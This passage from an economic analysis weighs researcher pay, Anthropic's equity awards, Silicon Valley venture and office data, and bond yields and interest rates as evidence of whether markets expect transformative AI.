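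These averages cover all employees, so they don't measure how scarce researchers are. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year. The advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

The date on which a stock award is valued can matter more than its size. The restricted stock units that Amodei received in June 2025 count as $9.26 million of his pay that year. By December they were worth about $30 million, and at the offer price of $83 a share in November 2026 they were worth about $143 million. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, officially received only $720,250 in 2025, with no new equity. But when Anthropic hired him in 2024, it gave him options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30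 each, and at the offer price the whole grant would be worth over $1.1 billion. That figure reflects the later rise in the share price, not what Anthropic decided in 2024 that a finance chief was worth.

A figure of $44 million per employee also circulated when Anthropic listed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* explains that it comes from multiplying the 2.8 billion shares behind all outstanding options and stock units by $83 a share, then dividing by 5,300 employees. The result combines several years of awards, many of them not yet vested, and ignores the price employees must pay to exercise their options. It also doesn't show how ownership is distributed. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million of vested equity, VCCircle reports, though Reuters could not verify the estimate. If it is roughly right, a minority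 must own most of the value.

Employees had some chances to sell shares before the listing. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million of shares from each eligible employee, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In April 2026 current and former employees and other shareholders could sell shares in a $4.66 billion offer at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the price seven months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

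Much of this wealth will eventually reach the payroll records, which count income from exercised options and vested shares as earnings. If someone extends Akcigit and colleagues' series to 2027, top pay will probably appear to rise sharply. Much of that rise will come from options that Anthropic granted in its first years at an exercise price of less than a dollar.

### Why pay rises with computing budgets

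If an AI developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to make that computing 0.5% more productive, her discovery is worth as much to the company as another $50 million of computing a year. The company could pay her $40 million a year and still gain. At a company that spends $100 million a year on computing, the same discovery is worth $500,000 a year.

Computing budgets have grown enormously within a few years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A 0.5% improvement by an equally skilled researcher would have been worth about $2 million a year in 2023 and is worth about $200 million now.

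This gain is only the most her employer would pay. With no other large employer, her only alternative might be a university, and a salary slightly above a professor's would be enough to hire her. Suppose a rival spends $4 billion a year on computing. It would pay up to $20 million for the same improvement, so her employer must offer slightly more. If the rival's budget doubles, her pay rises to about $40 million, although she is worth no more to her employer than before. Meta's arrival as a determined bidder could therefore raise pay across the industry. Its capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion, so a 0.1% gain in the productivity of that spending would more than cover even Deitke's reported $63 million a year.

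Epoch AI explains the large differences in researchers' pay with what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the *superstar effect*: small differences in ability lead to big differences in pay when one person's work reaches a very large market and several less able people can't replace her. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and an improvement to one model can reach them all. Computing power also limits how many experiments a company can run. If it can run ten, a very good researcher might learn something useful from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little if she learns the same two things. Superstars could therefore earn a hundred times as much as other researchers without being nearly a hundred times as good. Some of their pay may also be for what they know, since a researcher who remembers the results of a former employer's experiments can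 save a rival the cost of repeating them.

This calculation can justify high pay without a technological transformation. It works just as well if the computers choose advertisements, provided that more than one company has a large computing budget. Belief in a transformation could push pay even higher. If a company were racing for a prize worth $10 trillion, someone who raised its chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $100 million. Meta's executives may well have reasoned this way, but we cannot tell from the offers, because the company's computing budget is enough to justify them.

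Researchers' pay therefore adds little to the evidence from capital spending, because the same budgets drive both. It would add more if pay were rising much faster than budgets, or if companies with little computing power were offering researchers $100 million. But Anthropic's annual spending on computing has grown about 90-fold since 2023, and nothing suggests that researchers' pay has grown nearly as fast.

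### The finance premium before 2008

A trader who earns an extra 0.5% on $10 billion also adds $50 million a year. The economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef studied pay in American finance between 1909 and 2006. In the 1980s, people in finance earned about as much as similarly educated people in other industries. By 2006 they earned 50% more on average, and top executives earned 250% more. Philippon and Reshef attributed about half of the increase in the average premium to finance careers becoming less secure. Finance had also paid unusually well before the crash of 1929. Its relative pay fell after the government tightened regulation in the 1930s, and rose again as regulation loosened from about 1980.

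A large pay premium can last for well over a decade and end in a crash. Finance pay in 2006 would have been a very misleading sign of faster growth, since the financial crisis began the following year. Firms had been paying for profits they could keep, some of which came at the expense of other investors or later disappeared. AI companies likewise bid for researchers partly to take customers from one another. The comparison is limited, however, because better AI can raise productivity in other industries far more directly than better trading can.

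### When AI does part of the research

AI may also take over some of researchers' work, which could first raise their pay and later lower it. If a project needs ten hours of programming and one hour of judgement about what to try, and AI does the programming at negligible cost, a researcher can direct eleven projects in the time that one used to take. Her judgement becomes more valuable, as long as the company has enough computing to run the additional projects. If it can run only three, it needs fewer researchers, and only those with the best judgement are likely to earn more. Epoch AI expects automation to raise superstars' pay because people with good intuition and long experience will direct large numbers of AI systems.

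Anthropic seems to be at this stage. In September 2026 Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 to 5,300 over roughly the same period, so automation has not stopped it from hiring. The company chose these figures to impress investors, and the amount of code an engineer writes is a poor measure of what they achieve. Revenue per employee rose less than fivefold, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million, which is a large increase but far smaller than the rise in code.

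The effect on pay reverses once AI can also supply the judgement. If AI can choose experiments as well as a researcher can, for a few dollars of computing, no company needs to pay her millions to do it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI improve itself. If that works, researchers' pay could collapse just as a transformation begins.

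Falling pay would be ambiguous too. If AI disappointed, pay would fall because companies could no longer raise money. In an ordinary boom, it could fall because universities had trained more researchers, as commenters expected in 2015. Automation would be the most likely explanation if salaries fell while companies spent more on computing and AI improved faster. Total compensation might not reflect the drop in salaries, because the value of researchers' shares could be rising sharply at the same time.

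### Teamsters and the motor truck

Workers who expect a technology to replace them may ask for more money in the meantime. Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Obsolescence Rents* among American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn freight wagons. In their model, young people choose whether to enter an occupation that is hard to leave, knowing that demand for it could collapse at some uncertain date. Fewer of them enter, so employers have to pay a premium, the *obsolescence rent*, to those who do. The higher pay also attracts older workers, who expect to retire before the collapse. Before the technology takes over, wages should therefore rise, employment should fall and the workforce should get older.

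In 1910 the United States had about 10,000 registered trucks and 422,000 teamsters. By 1920 it had over a million trucks but still 351,000 teamsters. The number of teamsters then halved over the next decade. Cavounidis and colleagues used linked census records to follow individual men between censuses. Men who were 20 in 1910 were about a third less likely to become teamsters by 1920 than men of the same age a decade earlier. The oldest workers became more likely to become teamsters, which is hard to explain unless they were considering how long the job would last. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024) describes a similar ageing of the workforce among dressmakers and hat makers before department stores and ready-made clothes replaced them.

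The evidence on wages is weaker, as it comes from union pay scales in five cities and begins only in 1913. Teamsters' wages rose by 8.1% relative to similar trades by 1919, though this result was only marginally significant, and then fell by 19.8% in a year. The First World War could have raised demand for hauling, but Cavounidis and colleagues point out that railway freight barely changed between 1916 and 1920, except for a dip in 1919. However, railway freight is an imperfect guide to local deliveries by wagon.

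Payroll records suggest that, at least until 2021, the high pay of AI researchers did not include an obsolescence rent, which would have meant that they expected AI to replace them. The median age of AI researchers in industry fell from 39 to 37 and their numbers more than doubled, whereas a threatened occupation should have aged and shrunk. If the field began to age while pay kept rising, that would suggest that young people had started to expect automation.

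Cavounidis and colleagues applied the same test to other occupations, using 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to replace each one. Between 2005 and 2019, employment in an occupation certain to be replaced grew about 3.5% a year more slowly than in a completely safe one, while weekly earnings grew about 0.4% a year faster. Wages help show why young people are disappearing from an occupation. Employers have to pay more if young people are avoiding the occupation, but pay should stagnate or fall if employers have stopped hiring beginners.

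Workers' choices could be a useful sign because they depend less on investors' mood than capital spending or stock awards do. But teamsters reacted to the motor truck, an ordinary technology, a decade before it replaced them. An ageing workforce in one threatened occupation is therefore weak evidence of a transformation. Ageing across many kinds of office work at once would be stronger evidence. Even then, wages might not rise much, because young people can demand extra pay only if they have a safer occupation to choose instead.

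## Regional data: how much activity is concentrated in Silicon Valley

Regional figures depend heavily on how Silicon Valley is defined, and for AI the definition can determine whether they show a rise or a fall. The traditional definition excludes San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic, whose stock awards average well over $1 million per employee a year, have their headquarters.

### Where Silicon Valley ends

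The local nonprofit Joint Venture Silicon Valley publishes annual statistics in its *Silicon Valley Index*. The index covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties and four nearby cities, which together have 3.03 million people and 1.7 million jobs, and counts San Francisco separately. The table gives each area's share of the California total, mostly for 2025. Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares.

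| Share of California's | Silicon Valley | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9% | 4% |
| Economic output | 12% | 6% |
| Patents | 53% | 8% |
| Software developers | 36% | 9% |
| Newly funded startups | 22% | 57% |
| Venture capital | 32% | 52% |

Silicon Valley and San Francisco together received 30% of American venture capital in 2000 and 49% in 2025. San Francisco's share of that combined funding averaged about 13% in the decade after the dot-com boom, but reached 62% in 2025. If its share was also about 13% in 2000, the Valley without San Francisco fell from 26% of the national total to 19%. Using the old boundary, which excludes San Francisco, would therefore make Silicon Valley appear to have lost ground.

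Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south*, reports that leading companies in earlier booms often started in Silicon Valley, as Google and Apple did, and later expanded north into San Francisco. AI companies are now starting in the city and expanding south. The most sensible area for measuring AI activity is therefore San Francisco, San Mateo and Santa Clara counties combined, although many venture capital figures cover more of the Bay Area.

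The area's standing also depends on what is measured. WIPO's *San Jose–San Francisco, United States* (2026) ranks it first in the country but only third in the world as an innovation cluster, using a measure that includes international patent applications and scientific articles as well as venture deals.

### Why companies gather there

The economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why companies in one industry often settle near one another. A company that needs twenty chip designers can hire them quickly where thousands already live, and a designer whose startup fails can find another job without moving, which makes her more willing to join a startup. Specialised suppliers, which in Silicon Valley include law firms and venture investors, also set up where they have many customers. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that half of all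 money committed to American venture funds over the past decade went to the Bay Area. Ideas also spread when people talk and change employers, and changing employers is easier in California because its courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that ban people from joining a competitor.

All of this applies to any industry with specialised workers, such as film-making in Hollywood. But if being near other specialists also makes people much better at research, a growing cluster could speed up AI progress.

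Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tracked 109,846 American inventors through patents filed between 1971 and 2007. He defines a cluster as all the inventors in one field in one city. In computer science, the ten largest clusters held 69% of the country's inventors, and in semiconductors they held 77%. Moretti compared each inventor's yearly patents with the size of their cluster, controlling for lasting differences between inventors, firms, cities and fields. The elasticity was about 0.07, so doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's yearly patents by about 5%.

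Something other than the cluster might explain that 5%. Inventors might move to big clusters just as their careers are taking off, so Moretti examined their patents in the years before and after they changed cities. A local subsidy might also attract inventors and help them to patent more, so he predicted cluster sizes from the number of inventors that firms employed in other cities, which the subsidy should not affect.

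Michael Wiebe repeated the analysis and found errors in both tests, which he explains in *Moretti replication published in AER*. The first test did not use the changes in cluster size that came from moving. In the second, the code did not sort the data by city, so it calculated the prediction wrongly. When Wiebe corrected each test, he found no clear effect. The apparent gain in patent quality, measured by citations, also became a loss when he used a more usual way of handling patents with no citations. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original study, accepted his comment.

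Cluster size still correlates with patenting in the corrected results. This may be because productive people choose big clusters, but the results do not rule out an effect of the clusters themselves. Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline shrank the local cluster and inventors at other companies began to patent less. Wiebe's two main corrections do not affect that evidence, though it comes from a single city in economic trouble.

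Even by the original estimate, tripling the number of AI researchers around San Francisco would lead each to produce only about 8% more patents. Concentration is therefore unlikely to be a major cause of faster progress, though it may show where AI researchers want to work.

### How a few funding rounds move the regional share

Bay Area companies raised 69% of the venture capital invested in the United States in the second quarter of 2026 ($98.6 billion of $143.8 billion), according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly count by a research firm and the venture industry's trade association. Anthropic raised $65 billion of the Bay Area total in a single round. Without that round, the Bay Area's share would be 43% ($33.6 billion of $78.8 billion).

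The first quarter was similar. PitchBook-NVCA reports that five companies raised $195.6 billion, and Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026), a Chinese article on American venture funding, names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks. All five are Bay Area companies if we include xAI, as the *Silicon Valley Index* does. On that basis, the Bay Area raised $492 billion of the $732 billion raised nationwide in the eighteen months from January 2025, or about 67%.

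| Measure | Bay Area's share of the US total |
|---|---|
| Money, second quarter of 2026 | 69% |
| The same without Anthropic's round | 43% |
| Money, January 2025 to June 2026 | 67% |
| The same without the six rounds above | 49% |
| Number of deals, second quarter of 2026 | 21% |

Removing these rounds slightly understates the Bay Area's share, because other regions keep their own large ones. For example, the weapons maker Anduril, near Los Angeles, raised over $1 billion in the second quarter. The eighteen-month calculation overstates the share because it includes the giant rounds of 2025. PitchBook-NVCA found that half of that year's money went to 0.05% of deals, or about eight out of 16,000.

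Longer records also suggest that the typical startup is not much more likely to be in the region than it was a decade ago. Axios (2026) reports that California's share of American venture money rose from 47.2% in 2015 to 62% in 2025, while its share of deals slipped from 32.5% to 31.5%. But the Bay Area's share of American seed rounds, the earliest funding rounds, rose five percentage points in 2025 to about a third, according to CryptoRank, which cites the data company Crunchbase. The seed-round share is better evidence of a broad local upswing than the money totals, because no single company can move it much.

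AI funding is more concentrated than venture funding in general. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites the consultancy BCG's finding that more than 70% of North American AI venture money goes to the Bay Area, while the startups have become more spread out. Two San Francisco companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $132 billion and $95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, together about a third of all venture funding worldwide, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

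Whether funding has spread across more deals since the previous peak depends on which deals are counted. American startups raised $156 billion in 2019, $359 billion in 2021 and $413 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that there were 9,646 deals in that half-year, close to the pace of 2021. But Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026), which counts only deals from seed rounds to the fifth major round, reports little more than half as many in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2021.

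### Offices, jobs and people

Office leasing in San Francisco is recovering fast from a very low level. Vacancy fell from 34.7% to 29.7% in the year to mid-2026, the largest improvement in the country, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). At this pace, vacancy would take another five years to return to its 2019 level of about 5%. AI companies account for 30% of the space leased since 2023 and occupy about 10% of the city's office market, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market* (2026).

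Leasing figures make the recovery look more dramatic. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in the first months of 2026, a pace that The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) compares with the peak of 1996. But these figures include companies that move from one building to another, so vacancy is a better guide to how much more space companies are using.

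AI office leasing is also unusually concentrated. Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race* cites figures from the property firm CBRE that show AI companies have leased over 10 million square feet each in San Francisco and Silicon Valley since 2019, compared with 4 million in Manhattan and less than 3.7 million in Greater Boston.

The evidence is harder to interpret south of the city. The *Silicon Valley Index* gives an office vacancy rate of 22% for 2025, comparable to the worst of the dot-com bust, and reports that office asking rents fell by 5% after inflation. Neely cites a rate of only 14.1% for mid-2026 from Colliers, another property firm. Companies could hardly have filled that much space in half a year, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of the area and of an office. Although office rents fell, the median single-family home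 in the Valley sold for $1.98 million in 2025, more than most first-time buyers could afford.

| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Office vacancy, San Francisco | 29.7% in mid-2026 | About 5% in 2019, about 20% in 2021 |
| Tech jobs, Silicon Valley | 4% above 2019 in mid-2025 | Grew 51% between 2010 and 2025 |
| Population, Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 2.68 million in 2025 | 2.39 million in 2000, about 2.7 million in 2019, 2.64 million in 2021 |
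| Companies going public, Silicon Valley and San Francisco | 15 in 2025 | Nearly 50 in 2021 |
| Real output, Silicon Valley | 38% above 2015 in 2025 | Fell 18% between 2000 and 2003 |

Employment in Silicon Valley has not boomed. The region lost 13,100 jobs, or 0.8%, in the year to mid-2025, then regained about as many by December. The twenty largest technology employers cut their Bay Area staff by about 5% in 2025 while increasing their worldwide staff by 4%. Google cut about 4,000 local jobs, while Nvidia added 1,000, the most of any company.

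Layoff figures can exaggerate the decline. In *Silicon Valley c. 2025*, Hancock (2025) put layoffs since August 2022 at 13% of the Valley's tech workforce. But many of those people found other jobs, and unemployment was only 3.8% at the end of 2025. CBRE counted 10% more tech jobs in the Bay Area in 2024 than in 2021, though Dallas gained 26%. Tech employment seems to have grown slowly since 2019, and it is now falling at the largest companies.

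More people also move from the two counties to the rest of the United States than the reverse. Including migration from abroad, the counties have lost a net 112,900 residents since 2015, about 4% of their population. They lost a similar share in the six years after the dot-com bust, but people are now leaving during a funding boom. Housing costs and remote work could explain much of this, which makes population a poor measure of the technology industry's health.

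### Where the money is spent

Funding can rise sharply without creating many local jobs because AI companies spend so much of it on computing. In an invented example, a San Francisco company raises $10 billion, spends $7 billion on computing in Texas and $1 billion on local pay and rent, and keeps the rest. Venture statistics count the whole $10 billion as San Francisco funding, but only a tenth of it has entered the local economy. Anthropic had only a few thousand employees when it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

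Capital spending is even less local. Amazon and Microsoft, both based in the Seattle area, accounted for about 61% of the four hyperscalers' capex in 2025. Meta is based in the Valley but is building some of its largest data centres in Louisiana and Texas, where land is cheaper and power easier to obtain. Most of the advanced chips in these data centres are made in Taiwan, and much of the memory in South Korea. Some of the money returns to Silicon Valley because Nvidia designs its chips in Santa Clara and keeps a large profit on each one. That profit can raise local output, share prices and tax revenue without adding many jobs.

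The Valley's advantage is in specialised work, which economists measure with a *location quotient*, an industry's or occupation's share of local employment divided by its share of national employment. About one in nine employed residents of Santa Clara and San Mateo counties is a software developer, or 11%. The national share is roughly 1.2%, so:

location quotient = 11% ÷ 1.2% ≈ 9

Software developers are about nine times as common in Silicon Valley as in the country as a whole. They are about four times as common there as in California overall, since the Valley has 36% of the state's developers and 9% of its jobs.

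A high quotient does not mean that an industry is growing. If the Valley lost 5% of its developers while the country lost 10%, and total employment did not change, the quotient would rise by about 6% even though both had lost developers. The quotient also doesn't measure changes in what developers do. If a region replaced all its programmers of shopping websites with the same number of AI engineers, its quotient would stay the same.

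### Whether a local boom means a national one

Silicon Valley has boomed and slumped many times. Its chipmakers lost most of the memory market to Japanese companies in the 1980s, and the internet boom of the 1990s ended in a much deeper slump. Output in the Valley fell by 12% in 2001, 6% in 2002 and 1% in 2003, while American output grew in all three years, so even a local depression may not show up in the national figures.

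Local booms have been equally poor guides to whether a wider technological boom is starting. Joint Venture Silicon Valley's *2025 Silicon Valley Index* (2025) reports that the region's technology companies expanded for twelve years from about 2010. American economic growth stayed ordinary over that period. Much of what people now remark on in the region was already happening in 2019, when, according to the *2020 Silicon Valley Index* (2020), there were record numbers of very large funding rounds, record amounts of commercial space and fewer startups receiving money. Venture funding across the country more than doubled in 2021, but by 2023 it had fallen by more than half.

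Cache Merrill, a software consultant who had moved from the Bay Area to Utah, told LeadDev (2024) that the region was "notorious for large up and down swings", which made it hard to tell whether local changes meant anything elsewhere. Output in the Valley has grown in most years since the late 1990s. If a local upswing therefore has at least a 50% chance of occurring in ordinary times, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2 (1 ÷ 0.5), even if an upswing were certain to occur before a transformation.

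The region is also a small part of the American economy. Silicon Valley and San Francisco together produce about 18% of California's output, and California produces about 14% of the country's, so the region produces about 2.5% of national output. If its output doubled in a single year, that would directly raise national output by only about 2.5%. Most people who use AI work elsewhere, and much of what they gain from it would not affect San Francisco's office market.

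This boom is much larger than past swings and depends on one technology, whereas they involved several. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that American venture funding was $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, with 82.7% of it going to AI. At an annual rate, total funding is just over 2% of American GDP, twice the share in 2000, when startups raised about $105 billion.

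But the difference in scale comes almost entirely from the same six rounds. Without them, venture funding in 2026 is running at about 1.1% of GDP, roughly the same as in 2000, when the internet dominated venture funding as AI does now. A columnist who flew into San Francisco in 2025 wrote in The Irish Times' *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called* that every billboard on the way from the airport was related to AI, and thought the mood was the same as in the 1990s.

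It is new for investors to give so much money to so few companies. They might do this if they were sure that AI would transform the economy, but also if they expected a profitable industry with two or three winners, because the cost of computing favours large companies in either case. PitchBook-NVCA warns that relying on a single theme raises the risk of a broad correction.

This concentration will soon make the venture figures harder to interpret. The money Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing does not count as venture capital, and OpenAI has also filed to go public. Once both companies raise money from public shareholders, the Bay Area's share of venture funding could fall sharply, even if San Francisco's AI companies are raising more than ever.

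## Interest rates, productivity and other economy-wide measures

Capital spending, researchers' pay and venture funding mostly reflect the decisions of people who have already bet on AI. Interest rates on government bonds reflect the decisions of many more people, including pension funds, foreign central banks and savers who rarely think about AI. Productivity statistics measure what the economy produces, regardless of expectations. If only AI investors believed in the boom, these broader measures should look ordinary. But they are not fully independent of AI investment, because borrowing to build data centres can push interest rates up and the construction counts towards output.

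### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 this year and is sure that she will earn $100,000 next year. She has little reason to save and might prefer to borrow, because an extra dollar will matter less to her once she is richer. If everyone in the country expects the same, many people want to borrow and few want to lend, so the interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to wait. Economists summarise this as:

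*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. *θ* measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If someone's consumption rises by 1%, an extra dollar becomes worth about *θ*% less to them.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use an impatience of 1%, a *θ* of 1 and growth of 1%. With these values, a saver values a dollar next year at about 98 cents today, 1% less because she is impatient and another 1% less because she will be richer. She will lend a dollar only if she gets back about $1.02, a real interest rate of 2%, which they note is close to actual rates in rich countries. If growth were 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. Economists disagree about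 *θ*, but even at 0.5, near the bottom of the usual range, the rate would be 16%.

Expected extinction would also raise interest rates. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone within ten years has no reason to lend money for twenty. In the formula, the yearly probability of extinction adds to impatience, so a risk of 3% a year raises the interest rate by three percentage points. People who expect AI to make everyone rich and people who expect it to kill everyone should therefore both push rates up.

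Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them. The company that builds transformative AI might not be publicly traded.

There is some evidence that people who expect to die sooner save less. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But this evidence only covers people's expectations about their own deaths. Nobody has observed how people save when they expect humanity to end, and many might carry on as if they would survive.

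### What the interest rates of 2026 rule out

When the same three economists first made this argument, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He said markets still did not seem to predict a transformation soon "with any strong degree of confidence".

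That qualification matters a great deal, because the figure of 31% applies only if savers are certain. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If a transformation comes well before then, its owner will be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to her, and if humanity is extinct it will be worth nothing at all. An investor who gives these outcomes a combined probability of 10% will therefore pay about 10% less for the bond. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the yearly interest rate by only about a third of a percentage point. For a probability *p* and a bond that pays in *T* years:

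rise in the interest rate ≈ −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ *T*

| Probability of transformation or extinction before the payment | Rise in the 10-year rate, at most | Rise in the 30-year rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 30-year rate of 2.75% would be consistent with investors seeing about a 20% chance of a transformation if the rate would have been 2% without AI, and no chance if it would have been 2.75% anyway. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI to within three-quarters of a point. So the rates of 2026 are strong evidence that investors as a group are not nearly certain of a transformation, but very little evidence about whether they give it one chance in ten or none. The 10-year rate is a more sensitive test, but only of a transformation within the decade.

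### How well the argument holds up

Chow and colleagues tested whether expected growth raises interest rates by comparing 10-year real rates with professional forecasts of long-run growth. Some governments issue bonds whose payments rise with prices, so the yields on those bonds are already real rates. In countries with such bonds, real rates were about 0.6 points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth, and expected growth accounted for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variation in rates. For a larger sample, they had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from the yields on ordinary bonds. In that sample, the difference was only 0.2 points, and expected growth accounted for about 1% of the variation. These results come from a preliminary draft, and ordinary differences in growth forecasts are weak evidence of what savers would do if they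 expected 30% growth.

Many other things move interest rates. Governments with large deficits compete with other borrowers for savings, and central banks raise rates to fight inflation. Halperin thinks monetary policy probably explains most of the rise of roughly three to four percentage points in long-term rates since the depths of the pandemic. He thinks borrowing for data centres, such as a Meta bond of about $27 billion, has probably pushed rates up too. Part of the rise may therefore be an effect of AI capital spending rather than independent evidence for the beliefs behind that spending.

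He replies that growth of 10% or more would raise interest rates so much that other influences, such as deficits and central bank policy, could not hide the effect. He concedes that growth of 5%, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates. His argument also can rule out only a confident expectation of transformative growth, because an ordinary change in monetary policy could easily hide the effect of a 10% probability.

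Bond prices might also fail to reflect the views of people who expect a transformation. These people could profit before it arrives by betting that long-term rates will rise. If the real rate on a single-payment 30-year bond rose from 2.75% to 4.75%, the bond would lose about 44% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would gain. But the bet could lose money for years before other investors changed their minds, and buying AI shares instead might pay much more if a transformation does come. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars because they believe in a transformation. That is enough to fund many startups, but too little to noticeably affect yields in the market for American government debt, which is worth roughly $30 trillion.

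Chow and colleagues point out that their argument about interest rates holds even if ordinary savers are completely short-sighted, as long as investors in financial markets are not. Professional investors have strong reasons to get interest rates right, and they usually process information well. But they may not have thought carefully about an event with no precedent, in which case low rates are evidence of their inattention.

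Even well-informed savers might not react as the formula predicts. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula works if people become rich by having more of what they already buy, so that each extra dollar matters less. But the economist Philip Trammell has shown that new products can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects a $100,000 treatment that adds decades of healthy life to go on sale in 2040 has good reason to save for it. If enough of AI's benefits came from such products, interest rates might not rise much before a transformation, although an expectation of human extinction should still raise them.

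### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates on American government bonds have fallen around the release of major AI models, although they should rise if better models bring a transformation closer. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had already seen some of the models.

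Bond yields change every day for reasons unrelated to AI, so a pattern across 30 dates could be luck. To check this, the two economists drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of releases in each year, and measured how yields changed around them. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out luck by the usual standards. A different test, which shifted the yields in time but kept the release dates fixed, gave 8% and 15% for the two windows.

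The result became clearer when the study separated good news from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The expected arrival date of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that moved it earlier. Chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. This is the best reason to think that news about AI affected the yields.

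If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it did not. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 releases counted as bad news were not really bad news. Around those dates, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, even though they pushed back their forecast date for general AI under one particular definition.

Other results are reasons for caution. The fall in yields around the 17 releases can lose statistical significance if two or three particular dates are removed. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price showed much unusual movement, which is odd if investors had just learned something important about AI. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose after developers released open models, which anyone can use and modify, so the combined effect of all AI releases may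 be smaller. The 30-year real rate was at its highest for decades in March 2026, so yields must have risen at other times by more than they fell around releases.

The formula gives strange answers when applied to the falls in yields. Lower yields should mean that investors expect slower growth, or see less chance of extinction or of an economy so rich that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly probability of those extreme outcomes by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Losing 1.5 points would wipe out most of the growth that Americans normally expect. The probability could fall by 2.9 points only if investors in 2022 had put it at 2.9% a year or more.

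They therefore consider why yields could fall even when investors expect faster growth. Good news for AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains, partly in government bonds. Faster growth would also raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that investors expect effects well beyond the technology industry, but those effects need not amount to a transformation. An ordinary boom could also lower yields by enriching shareholders who save a lot or by improving the government's finances, so the fall in yields does little to show whether investors expect a boom or a transformation.

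### Two models with opposite predictions

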